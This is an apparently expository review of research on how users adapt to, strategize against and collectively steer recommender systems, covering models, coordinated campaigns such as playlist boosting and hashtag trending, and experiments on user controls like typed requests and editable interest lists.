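Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also simulate a platform that adapts. Every eighteen steps it tries a random recommendation, and in between it repeats whichever one has earned it the most so far. Users who were still clicking had sudden shifts of opinion after these trials, and the adaptive users responded by clicking less. The trials could not shift the opinions of users who had tapered off, because they had already stopped clicking. In the long run the platform settled on one recommendation, and users went back to behaving much as they do in the proofs.

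A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), makes two changes to the model. Users now click with some probability, which the adaptive user cuts each time her opinion drifts too far, and their friends' opinions influence them whether they click or not. Both changes make things harder for the adaptive user. If always clicking would push her opinion past her tolerance, her probability of clicking is certain to fall to zero. As long as she clicks fairly often, she will eventually have a run of clicks long enough to exceed her tolerance, and her policy never raises the probability again. She therefore ends up like the user who tapers off, and no longer settles at the compromise of five articles in eight.

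Quitting doesn't fully return her to her original opinion either, because the platform still influences her through her friends. If everyone she knows also started at −1 but clicks on everything, they will have settled at 0.5. With α = β = 0.2 and all the social weight on her friends, she settles at −0.25 without opening any articles.

The adaptive user, on the other hand, hardly affected the platform in a simulation where the platform explored and the 99 other users clicked on everything. The overall click rate barely moved, and it could have fallen by at most 0.9 percentage points even if she had stopped clicking. I would not read much into this about her influence on the platform, because the other 99 users gave it no reason to prefer one recommendation to another. The proofs do not settle the question, since they assume that the adaptive user has no effect on anyone else's opinion.

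### A user who plans ahead

The adaptive user looks back at how far she has drifted. A strategic user looks forward, and chooses what to do now partly for its effect on later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, put the difference in symbols. Let Z be a recommendation, B the user's behaviour in response, U(Z, B) what she gets out of it, and π her policy, meaning the rule by which she chooses B:

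naive: π(Z) = the B that maximizes U(Z, B)

strategic: π = the policy that maximizes the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

A naive user does whatever is best for her at this moment, ignoring how it affects later recommendations. A strategic user maximises the total she expects to get from all T recommendations, knowing that her behaviour now affects which ones come later. When T is 1, the two behave the same way.

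Cen and colleagues illustrate this with someone who enjoys a cat video but fears that watching it will lead the platform to recommend only cat videos. Suppose, similarly, that a viewer would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a dumpling video. She expects that if she watches it, every later video will be about dumplings and worth only 0.2 to her, because she will be sick of them. If she skips it, she expects a mixed feed worth 0.5 a video. With three more videos to come, watching gives her 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and skipping gives her 1.5, so she watches. With four more to come, the totals are 1.8 and 2.0, so she skips a video that she would have enjoyed. The longer she expects to stay on the platform, the less reliable her skips are as evidence of her taste.

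Her choices depend on what she believes about the algorithm, which may be false. If she thinks the platform learns from likes and ignores watching time, she will watch the video without liking it. If it actually learns mostly from watching time, it will recommend dumpling videos anyway. Cen and colleagues used a music player to test whether people behave this way. They changed what listeners believed about the algorithm while the songs stayed random.

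The earlier *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analysed how a user's planning affects the platform. The platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user types that it can recognize. The user then chooses the strategy that will serve her best in the long run, allowing for the effort of acting against her immediate wishes. The platform watches her behaviour, updates its belief about her type, and recommends accordingly.

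The main example concerns films. The platform sorts users into three types: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedies, and those who click on anything. Suppose it has ten films of each genre, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she naively clicks on everything she likes, the platform classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and gives her a feed that is half comedy. She likes half of what she sees. If she ignores the two comedies, the platform classifies her as a horror fan, and she likes 80% of what she sees. The platform earns something from each click, so it does better too, even though it now has a false picture of her.

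A user's strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff if the platform's algorithm stays fixed and its interests match the user's. Cen and colleagues describe this behaviour as a form of coordination, in which the user gives the platform information it could not have inferred from honest clicks.

### When planning misleads the platform

The platform can mispredict the effect of changing its recommendations. Suppose the film service decides to show fewer violent films, and most of the horror films she likes are violent. Because its records show no clicks by her on comedies, the company expects to lose most of her clicks. But she would stop hiding her liking for comedies, because pretending to be a horror fan would no longer benefit her. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict a loss from such a change when it would actually gain.

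More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would a more detailed model of users. The proof covers platforms that can represent almost any pattern of behaviour, and new algorithms that differ only slightly from the old one. A small change to the algorithm can lead the user to switch strategies, and the old records then no longer reflect how the user behaves.

A better model of users can even make things worse. Suppose the platform adds a fourth type to its list, close to the way she behaves when she is pretending, but with a feed she doesn't like. Her pretence no longer works, so she has to behave even less naturally to get a decent feed, and the platform may end up with fewer clicks than before.

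Companies may respond to users who plan ahead by switching to a signal that people don't think about. Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook noticing that people ration their likes and tracking how long they pause on each post instead. Once people learn about the change, they start to manage their scrolling as well.

The proofs show that bad cases exist but not that they are typical. They also assume that the user knows the platform's algorithm completely. Cen and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect the problems to be more severe without it. I think they are right about the misleading records, but the positive results would also be weaker, because a user can coordinate with a platform only if she predicts it correctly. If she hides her liking for comedies from a system that would have handled it well, she loses two comedies and gains nothing.

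None of this happens with naive users, because their behaviour doesn't depend on the algorithm. Records from one algorithm are therefore a sound guide to how they will behave under another, provided that the platform's models of users are fine-grained enough. Cen and colleagues conclude that platforms should make planning unnecessary. They call a platform trustworthy when a user has nothing to gain by planning and gets at least some minimum benefit by behaving naturally. The second condition matters because people would also have no reason to plan on a platform that recommended only videos everybody hates. They suggest offering several algorithms, so that a user can ask for comedies when she wants them, and better ways to give feedback.

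Anyone outside the company who pools users' records, as Bodo and colleagues proposed, faces the same difficulty. Click records show how people behaved under the algorithm of the time, but they are weaker evidence of what those people would do, or how well off they would be, under a different one.

### Users who exaggerate their differences

In the models so far, the user gains by planning, but when many people plan, they change what each response means, and some of them can lose. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this as a signalling game, in which people choose their actions partly for what those actions reveal about them.

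The platform first announces how it will turn users' records into recommendations. In a trial period, which engineers call a cold start, it shows each new user a random mixture of videos. It then picks one kind of video for each user based on what they watched. The main example has three kinds of video, which I call football, comedy and knitting. The majority of users like all of the football videos, most of the comedy and none of the knitting. The minority like most of the comedy, most of the knitting and none of the football. All users value the later recommendations twice as much as those in the trial.

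Comedy is the difficult case because both groups like it. Suppose the platform assumes that nobody is planning ahead and has learned to treat anyone who watches comedy but no knitting as a football fan. According to Haupt and colleagues, the majority then keep watching only what they like, while the minority watch no comedy and every knitting video, including the ones they don't enjoy. This makes the minority look more like a stereotype of their group than they really are. If "most" means 90%, their enjoyment during the trial falls from 0.60 to 0.27 on the example's scale, while the majority's does not change.

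Haupt and colleagues argue that users who hide some of their tastes can make other members of their own group worse off. If all the knitters avoid comedy, the platform's data will suggest that knitters dislike comedy, and a knitter who watches one funny video will look like a football fan. Each knitter would be at least as well off if the others chose videos according to their real tastes.

The example is only partly correct. The formula Haupt and colleagues give for the size of the minority makes it more than half of all users. Once the sign error in the formula is corrected, the minority has to be at least 43%. Once a knitter has avoided all comedy, the platform's rule will certainly class her as a knitter, so she gains nothing by watching knitting videos she dislikes. She would avoid comedy but watch only the knitting she enjoys.

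The pretence is not inevitable either. If everyone behaves honestly, the platform does best by recommending comedy to people who watched neither football nor knitting, because both groups like 90% of it. A knitter likes comedy as much as knitting, so she loses nothing later by being honest. This is true whether the minority make up 20% or 45% of users.

If the knitters avoid comedy, both groups are worse off. The trial in the example is so short that 53% of the majority, the football fans, leave it without having watched anything. When the knitters make up 45% of users and avoid comedy, an empty record is more likely to belong to a knitter, so the platform recommends knitting videos to all of these football fans. If the knitters watched comedy honestly, the platform would instead recommend comedy to these fans, who like most of it. The knitters enjoy the trial less and gain nothing afterwards,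 since they would like 90% of their later recommendations either way.

The paper also has a more general result. If the platform serves at least two kinds of content, nobody is indifferent between them, and everyone likes some but not all of each kind, then once people care enough about the future, at least one group will gain by distorting what it watches. Honest behaviour by everybody therefore cannot last. The football and knitting example does not meet these conditions, because the knitters like comedy and knitting equally.

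In this model, users pretend even though the platform has exactly the same goal as they do. In the film example the platform's goal was clicks, and one might have blamed that for the pretending. Here the distortion arises because the platform takes people's behaviour at face value. But Haupt and colleagues also assume that people know the platform's rule, that they don't remember their earlier choices during the trial, and that the platform stops learning when the trial ends. A real platform keeps learning, so a knitter who had avoided comedy at first could start watching it later and correct the platform's picture of her tastes, though she might also have to keep avoiding it for longer.

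A platform that anticipated the exaggeration would do at least as well by its users overall. But it would have to know what people are really like, and most of its evidence comes from people who may be planning ahead. Haupt and colleagues therefore look for remedies that need less knowledge. A platform could count a minority as somewhat larger than it appears in the data, which helps that group at some risk to others. It could also choose trial videos that people enjoy and that reveal differences between viewers.

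The platform could also promise not to learn from comedy at all, which Haupt and colleagues call an automatic incognito mode. The knitters could then watch comedy freely. Haupt and colleagues expect that some knitters might later get worse recommendations, because an empty record would no longer suggest that a user is a knitter. The platform could avoid this by recommending comedy. In this example, it could more simply stop personalizing and recommend comedy to everyone. Each person would like 90% of what they saw, and no one would have a reason to pretend.

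## Users who act together

The knitters who avoid comedy are trying to improve their own feeds, but other users try to change what strangers see. TikTok users who believed that the platform was suppressing Black creators, or books by marginalized authors, have organized to like and comment on the posts they wanted others to find. One person acting alone has very little effect, because a recommender system weighs her activity against everybody else's. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Ekaterina Fedorova, Madeline Kitch and Chara Podimata work out when a group can succeed.

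### Boosting what the system overlooks

Their model has many users and one recommender system. Each user has a true level of interest in every item but may choose a different level of engagement. The system tries to recommend each user's favourite item, but it cannot show every item to every user, so it learns only an approximation of their engagement. It reduces the table of everyone's engagement to a few patterns of taste and drops any pattern whose strength (its "singular value") is no higher than a limit. A system that can explore more has a lower limit. When the members of a group all like the same single item and score it 1, the strength of their pattern is the square root of the group's size.

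Suppose that football, comedy, cooking and news have 400 fans each, and that 100 other people like only knitting. Each popular taste has a strength of 20 and knitting has a strength of 10. If the limit is 12, the system learns nothing about knitting and gives the knitters something popular that they don't want, even though it is designed to recommend what they like.

Some fans of the popular genres now decide to help, and engage with knitting videos as if their interest were 0.8.

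| Who joins in | Strength of the weakest pattern | What the knitters get |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 | Something popular |
| One football fan | 10.03 | Football |
| 76 people, 19 from each genre | 12.04 | Knitting |
| 400 people, 100 from each genre | 14.7 | Knitting |
| All 400 football fans | 7.6 | Football |

One person hardly changes the strength of the pattern, but 76 people out of 1,600 are enough to change it noticeably. The last row shows that a large group can still fail. If every football fan also engages with knitting, the system treats the two as a single taste and keeps recommending football to the knitters.

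Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign will work if it meets two conditions. Participants must score the boosted item below their own favourites, or the system will start recommending it to them too. The campaign must also satisfy

α² < min{σ², η²c + s} − η × √n × A

where α is the limit, η the score that participants give the boosted item, c the number of participants, and s the sum of the squared scores from the item's real fans. On the popular side, σ is the strength of the weakest popular taste, n the number of popular items, and A the highest total score that participants give to any one of them. A is large when the participants all like the same thing, which is what goes wrong with the football fans. For the 400 people from all four genres, the right-hand side is 356 − 160 = 196, comfortably above 12² = 144. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this example they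 require 184 participants, although 76 would do.

When the conditions hold, the majority still get their favourites and the knitters now get theirs. Nobody's recommendations become worse, but they improve only for fans of the boosted item, not for other neglected groups. The calculation also leaves out the time participants spend on videos that don't interest them.

The platform gains as well, even if participants think of the campaign as a protest. If it aims for accuracy, it now satisfies 1,700 people instead of 1,600. If it aims for total engagement, that rises from 1,700 to 2,020, because 400 people have each added 0.8. The rise in engagement doesn't depend on the campaign succeeding, since the football fans' failed campaign would raise it by the same amount. People who protest by refusing to engage would lower it.

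Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers log books. They trained a language model on the records of 85,238 readers to predict which two of four new young-adult books a reader would shelve. In 149 cases, the reader had shelved a book by one of ten niche authors and the alternatives included books by popular authors. The model picked the niche book in 47 of them. The researchers then altered the records of 80% of the readers who had shelved one of the thirty most popular new books, adding to each record one of the ten niche books and an older book by one of the ten authors. After training on these records, the model picked the niche book in 145 of the 149 cases, and its overall accuracy barely changed. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed too, but did not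 test any.

### How many people try

The same researchers surveyed 100 adults in the United States on 7 May 2025 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They asked about attempts to change other people's recommendations as well as one's own.

| Whose recommendations they wanted to change | Had engaged for this purpose | Had avoided engaging for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
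| Their own | 68% | 62% |
| Other people's | 20% | 20% |

In all, 32% had engaged with content or avoided engaging with it to affect other people's feeds, fewer than the 57% who believed their behaviour affects what others see. Of the 20 people who had engaged to influence others, 16 wanted to promote particular creators or sources. One had liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video so that more people would see it. Of the 20 who had avoided engaging, eight wanted to keep harmful content from spreading.

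With a sample of 100, the 32% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and people who take paid online surveys may be unusually aware of algorithms. Some answers also fit the question poorly. One person counted among those who avoided content for others' sake wrote that engaging in politics was "just too dangerous", which sounds more like self-protection. A substantial minority say they have tried to influence other people's feeds, but the survey does not show how often they succeed.

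### Fans who reorder playlists

A small group can do much better if it chooses its signals carefully. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) describes a hypothetical group of fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. Each fan adds the song once to a playlist she already has, choosing only its position.

They tested this on a model that the music service Deezer had used for its listeners, and trained it on a million playlists by American Spotify users. The model learns which songs tend to follow which. Almost half of the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so the model has very little evidence about what should follow them. Fans who put the new song right after the rarest song in each playlist can therefore supply much of that evidence. Larger groups do better by putting it just before popular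 songs.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner varied the group's size from 10 to 20,000 playlists. They measured success as the share of other playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans had changed. Changing as few as 60 playlists could raise this ratio to 25, about 40 times the figure for an average song that appeared equally often. With about 200 playlists, or one in 5,000, the ratio averaged 23, so the model recommended the song for roughly one playlist in 220. The same 200 fans gained nothing when they did not coordinate where to put the song. When 2,000 fans each chose a random position, the ratio was 4, compared with 11 for those who used the rare songs.

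The fans need to know which songs are rare, but platforms don't publish their training data. The researchers used Spotify's public play counts instead, and a group with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the gain it would have had with perfect information.

Every slot the new song gains is lost by another song. The losses fell on songs at all levels of popularity, and no song lost nearly as much as the new one gained. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced one that suited the listener in fewer than 15% of its recommendations. These results come from a model trained offline, with only one campaign at a time and a platform that did not try to stop the fans.

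*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes experiments, some of them with recommender systems, in which two groups pursue separate goals at the same time, for example by promoting or demoting items. A second group reduced the first one's success by up to 75%. If fans of many artists adopted the playlist trick, each group would probably gain much less than the 2024 figures suggest.

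### Burying content is harder

De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, asked what a hostile group could do with the "Not Interested" button. They studied a recently proposed kind of recommender that guarantees that the average share of unwanted videos in people's feeds stays within a set limit. The recommender uses one filter for everybody, based on how often a sample of users pressed the button. Suppose the limit is 2% and the sample contains 4,000 people. If 40 of them flag everything they see, they use up one percentage point of the limit, and the filter has to keep unwanted videos to about 1% for everyone else.

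Coordinated flagging can make the filter so strict that the system runs short of videos and repeats ones people have already seen. In simulations with data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, 40 users who flagged at most 1% of their videos lowered a standard measure of ranking quality for other people by up to 20%. This is a worst case, in which the attackers know which videos the system considers safest and flag those. Attackers who chose videos by their number of likes or place in the ranking did little damage unless they flagged about a tenth of what they saw.

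The group could not suppress a chosen topic. When its members flagged every video in one category, that category lost no more exposure than when they flagged the same number of videos at random, because the filter depends on the number of flags, not on the videos' topics. De Toni and colleagues found that setting the filter separately for each user reduces the damage. Their result applies only to this design. Many systems learn which videos people flag, and a group might find it easier to suppress a topic on those.

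Small groups had large effects in both studies because other users had provided little data on the rare songs in one and the unwanted videos in the other. Kuaishou users report only about 0.002% of what they see. When data is this scarce, even one account can matter. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) cites work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian in which a single malicious bot influenced a group's outcomes through a recommender.

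### Two campaigns

Simulations can't show whether real campaigns change real rankings. The best evidence comes from India's 2019 general election. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined more than 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Organizers used these groups to tell supporters when to post a hashtag on Twitter, and linked to a document of ready-made tweets. On 19 March, for example, they asked members to post at 9 a.m. with a hashtag praising Prime Minister Narendra Modi, to "demonstrate our strength & support for Modi Ji". By 9:30 the hashtag was on Twitter's nationwide list of trending topics, where it stayed for eight hours.

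Jakesch and colleagues found 75 such campaigns, 69 of which reached the nationwide list. On average only 141 people copied the ready-made tweets, although most campaigns needed about 5,000 tweets in half an hour to trend. The rest were retweets and ordinary conversation. We can't know how many of the hashtags would have trended anyway, but coincidence is unlikely because many trended within minutes of the appointed time. The trend list is a simpler target than a personalized feed, since it ranks topics largely by sudden bursts of posts. The study could not measure any effect on the election.

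In the "blockout" of May 2024, users blocked celebrities on X, TikTok and Instagram to press them to take a stand on the war in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Participants also hoped to shrink the stars' audiences and incomes and to lower their priority in the algorithms, according to *Blockout 2024* (2024), a report by the entertainment site MEAWW. There is no comparable measurement of the blockout's effects. The MEAWW report repeated figures from the broadcaster NPR showing that Taylor Swift lost about 300,000 followers on TikTok and 50,000 on Instagram in a week. A rumour that Kim Kardashian had lost three million could not be confirmed from public statistics, according to Know Your Meme.

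Follower counts don't show whether the campaign changed TikTok's ranking, so that fewer people who had not blocked Swift saw her videos. It may have, because platforms can treat blocks as negative signals, but any effect had little time to build up. Blundon (2025) calls the campaign short-lived in a master's thesis, *The Social Obligation Paradox*.

### The same leverage for other aims

Tactics that help fans promote a neglected singer can also help people silence someone they hate. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) reports that anti-trans users falsely report queer content as inappropriate to train the platform's algorithm, while queer and trans users try to push it the other way. People can also buy coordinated engagement, and De Toni and colleagues cite research that put the price of engagement from 100 real people at between 80 cents and three dollars.

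It is hard to tell legitimate campaigns from manipulation, even with good evidence. Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone paid the Indian participants, most of whom joined only one or two campaigns and seem to have been sincere supporters. But organizers, most likely the party's own social media department, wrote the messages and chose when to post them. Twitter's rules allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause but forbade "artificial" amplification, and these campaigns did some of both.

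Researchers who model collective action can reply that they describe how groups influence algorithms without judging the groups' aims. De Toni and colleagues use "collective" and "adversaries" interchangeably, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that famous artists could use the playlist strategy to widen their lead over unknown ones. The reply is fair as far as influence is concerned, since the mathematics is the same whoever uses it. Knowing how this influence works also helps platforms defend themselves.

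The reply doesn't apply to the claim that campaigns make people better off, because that depends on what they promote. In the knitting example, suppose 600 people, 150 from each popular genre, boost a propaganda video that nobody likes. The pattern is strong enough for the system to learn (12.3), and the video's total score of 480 is higher than each popular genre's 400. The system still has no information about the knitters, so it recommends whatever is most popular, which is now the propaganda. The model records no loss, because its scores cannot go below zero and the knitters had no interest in football either.

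## Experiments that change what people know or control

Models show what would happen if people planned ahead or acted together, but not whether anyone does. Experimenters can find out by randomly varying the information people get about an algorithm, or the controls they have over it, and comparing what they do.

### A music player that never learned

Cen and colleagues ran the most direct test of planning. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme. Participants spent two five-minute sessions on a music player that the researchers had built. It drew on 196 bestselling songs in 16 genres, and participants could like, dislike, skip or restart a song or jump ahead within it.

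The researchers varied whether participants had future recommendations to plan for and what they believed about the algorithm. At the start, they told about half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what people in general like. After a warm-up session, and before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave the rest no new information. Combining the two opening messages with these three conditions made six groups.

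In fact the player chose every song in both sessions at random. On a real platform, someone who likes more pop songs gets more pop, which changes what she likes next, so a researcher can't tell whether her beliefs or the songs changed her behaviour. Here all six groups heard the same mixture of music on average, so only their beliefs could explain the differences.

People who believed that likes and dislikes counted pressed those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time counted. The table compares each information group with the people who learned nothing new, and people who were promised recommendations with those who were not. A fast skip is a skip within five seconds.

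| What people believed | Likes and dislikes | Fast skips | Other clicks on the player | Variation in listening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count | 2.9 more | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.06) |
| Listening time counts | 3.0 fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.06) |
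| Recommendations will follow | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | 6.9 more | Significantly lower |

Someone who thinks listening time counts could play her favourites for longer and leave the other songs sooner. Her listening time would then vary more from song to song, while the average stayed the same. The information groups differed in the expected direction, but the differences just missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The promise of recommendations reduced the variation, probably because people moved through all the songs faster. Among those expecting recommendations, 63% averaged less than 30 seconds a song, against 54% of the others.

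Information also changed how many people ignored the buttons. Of those who thought likes counted, 4% rated one song or none, compared with 15% of those who learned nothing new and 23% of those who thought listening time counted. The incentive hardly changed this share. It made active people more active, raising the share who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%.

### Planning or obliging the researchers

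People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation for their results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess that the researchers were comparing two, and the description did not indicate which behaviour mattered. People who expected recommendations also used the pause and back buttons more, although the instructions never mentioned them.

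Cen and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They note that people who thought listening time counted pressed like and dislike less, although nobody had mentioned those buttons to them. But people told that the algorithm uses something else can infer that the buttons matter less, whether they are planning ahead or trying to help the researchers. Cen and colleagues also call the effect of the likes instruction on variation in listening time significant, but it is one of the results with p = 0.06. Finally, they point out that the promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older people only 1.3 more, and argue that a demand effect should not depend on age. But the age difference in the promise's effect on likes and dislikes was not significant, and older and younger people may have different ideas of what a researcher wants.

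If people plan ahead, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those expecting recommendations, because the others gain nothing by tailoring their signals. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people bring from services such as Spotify a belief that likes are the best way to steer an algorithm. Some people may also have followed the information simply to cooperate. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of planning, and it was larger among people with more to gain. Frequent users of music services rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, and occasional users only 1.5 more.

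### What the listeners said about their own habits

In a survey after the experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. People seem to be poor judges of whether they have changed their behaviour, because those who did not report a change also adjusted how often they pressed like and dislike according to what they had learned about the algorithm.

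The researchers then asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. They had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times. On average, it counted 47% as clearly describing behaviour meant to shape future recommendations, 28% as describing no such behaviour and 25% as unclear. The 47% is rough, because the standard deviation across the ten runs was 19 percentage points. The question also included examples, which may have prompted some people to agree.

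The answers are more useful as descriptions of behaviour. One participant sometimes likes a song but doesn't press the button, because "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos". Others do the reverse, such as a Blink-182 fan who hated the song that came up in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping for similar bands. Some people leave a playlist running for a day or two to bring in a new genre. Others browse in private mode or keep several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend doesn't affect their recommendations. The survey confirms that some people ignore songs they like, a behaviour that the usual correction of click data misses, but it does not give their number separately.

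### When the system learns from the change

The songs did not change in response to what participants did, so the experiment shows that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but not that the algorithm changes in turn. It also leaves open whether the extra likes would have led to better recommendations. Real platforms rarely tell people which signals count most, so users have to form their own beliefs. People may also treat news or job listings differently from how they treated music in a ten-minute session.

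*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides evidence of how a recommender responds to users, from a large randomized field experiment on a platform. A temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort meant to promote social good, changed what users did. The recommender apparently learned from the new behaviour and showed people more of some categories of content. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, so the effort backfired by making the platform more engaging. The researchers infer that the recommender learned because persuasion or novelty would not easily explain several of the patterns together, such as the shift between categories and the differences between users. The people in this experiment were responding to the campaign and did not need to think about the algorithm.

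### Explanations without control

Platforms could also tell people more about the system, or let them change it. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate these approaches, using five versions of a news site. One only displayed recommendations. Another added a notice explaining what data the site would collect, without letting visitors refuse. The other three combined the notice with a choice to accept or decline data collection, a setting for how much of the news the AI would recommend, or both.

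The planned experiment would recruit 500 participants, about 100 for each version, and ask how much influence they felt they had, how transparent the system seemed and whether they trusted it. The paper reports no results, so it doesn't show whether explanations help without control. They might even do harm, because a notice that readers can't act on could remind them that someone else is deciding.

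Every version ended with the same twelve headlines. ChatGPT had written 50, and Wu and colleagues chose twelve that appealed to both Democrats and Republicans in a pre-test with 55 people. Readers who asked for no AI recommendations would therefore get the same news as readers who asked for only AI recommendations, and readers who declined data collection would see a note calling the selection random. Wu and colleagues kept the headlines identical so that any difference in people's ratings had to come from the process, but this also means the study can measure only how control feels to readers.

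The team's later work, *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, explored finer controls in a mock-up of TikTok. Users could set how much each of five kinds of data counted, including their searches and their friends' activity, and choose whether recent or long-term behaviour mattered more. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most. In interviews, 19 people found that such features helped them interpret their recommendations and trust the system. The interactive mock-up was made in a design program, so they were judging controls with no recommender system behind them.

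### Asking for films in ordinary language

Sliders make people describe themselves in the system's terms, as König complained. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type what they want instead. Their method adds one term to the usual ranking formula:

score(u, i, r) = usual score(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request user u has typed, v estimates how satisfied she would be with item i given that request, and w sets how much the request counts. Suppose the woman with the dumpling video asks for less cooking tonight. Her usual scores are 0.75 for the dumplings and 0.50 for the football clip. If v is 0.1 for the dumplings and 0.7 for the football, and w is 1, the totals are 0.85 and 1.20, so the football clip ranks first. Her history still counts, which is useful because people rarely type out all their preferences.

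A language model could estimate v by reading each item alongside the request, but that would be far too slow for a large catalogue. Carroll and colleagues had one model write requests and another score how well films matched them, which gave 220,000 examples. They then trained smaller models to turn each request and each film into a list of numbers, so that the dot product of the two lists approximates the score. The system can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one quick calculation. The request can therefore affect which films the system selects as candidates, as well as their order. This partly answers the objection that people choose only among options the platform has already selected.

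The researchers first tested how far requests could move a feed. They took pairs of users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and tried to make one user's top ten list resemble the other's. A program tried filters for genre and decade, and then a language model refined typed requests over up to three rounds. Filters alone closed much of the gap between the lists, and requests cut the remaining gap by about 30% to 45%, depending on how different the two users were. However, the language model could see the target list, while real people have only a rough idea of what they want.

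The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and typed requests, and the order varied. The system based its recommendations on each person's ratings. The first four rows give average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and typed requests | Significant? |
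|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Needed a lot of effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

The gain in expressing preferences is large, but the gains in control and satisfaction are smaller and only just significant (p = 0.046 for each). Carroll and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a real drop. The participants were mostly young film enthusiasts recruited through social media, university channels and personal contacts. People who watch a few films a month and enjoy talking about them are probably better than most at describing what they want.

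Some participants used this freedom to make vague requests. One wrote a detailed request and then decided, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". She preferred to leave some of the choice to the system, much as Brown would have advised.

### Requests on a live platform

Several platforms have introduced plain-language controls. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* lists Meta's test of "Dear Algo", which lets people post requests to their feed on Threads, and a YouTube experiment with a prompt for a custom feed. The article also cites CTRL-Rec as a study of people asking for things like "more local news", but participants in that study asked for films.

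The best evidence on whether such requests change a real feed comes from Instagram. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model lists a person's interests based on their recent activity. The person can read part of the list, add interests and remove others. The system keeps these edits separate from its own inferences and gives them precedence, so later behaviour cannot silently undo them. The researchers work for Meta, which runs Instagram.

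The 393 users who reviewed the list rated as accurate about 88.5% of the 7,261 interests they saw. Of the entries they rejected, 41% described things they had watched without being interested in them. A system that infers interests from behaviour can be expected to make such errors, and Kim and colleagues heard similar accounts from young adults who engaged with posts they did not value.

When someone adds an interest such as painting, the system may have no record of them watching videos about it. It therefore searches for painting videos by topic, raises their scores and reserves a few of the top places for these videos. On average, people received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. A separate model that analyzed the videos classified 87.2% of a sample of matches as on topic.

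Guo and colleagues then removed these measures one after another for randomly chosen groups of users. Same-day matches fell by 8.7 percentage points without the higher scores, by another 11.1 without the reserved places and by another 13.7 without the special search. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but the total of 33.5 points does not. This randomized comparison shows, as the music player could not, how much of what people see on a live system depends on the platform acting on their requests.

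Removing an interest is harder to test, because success means that something does not appear. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a person who wants to avoid a subject that upsets them. A few mistakes may matter more to that person than many good matches. In another randomized test on Instagram, Guo and colleagues found that a stronger filter reduced the same-day return of removed interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter. They do not report how often removed interests still came back.

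People liked 11.55% of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they skipped more of the requested videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. A system that learned only from viewing time would treat the requested videos as unwanted. The comparison was not randomized, however, and the requested videos may have been less well chosen because the system had less data on these people's taste in painting than on their taste in comedy.

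Guo and colleagues also had to limit how often each interest appeared, because promoting every match would fill the feed with one subject. Better counting of what people had already seen reduced their measure of this problem by 15.4% over six days. Some of the music listeners held back their likes because they feared their recommendations would narrow in this way.

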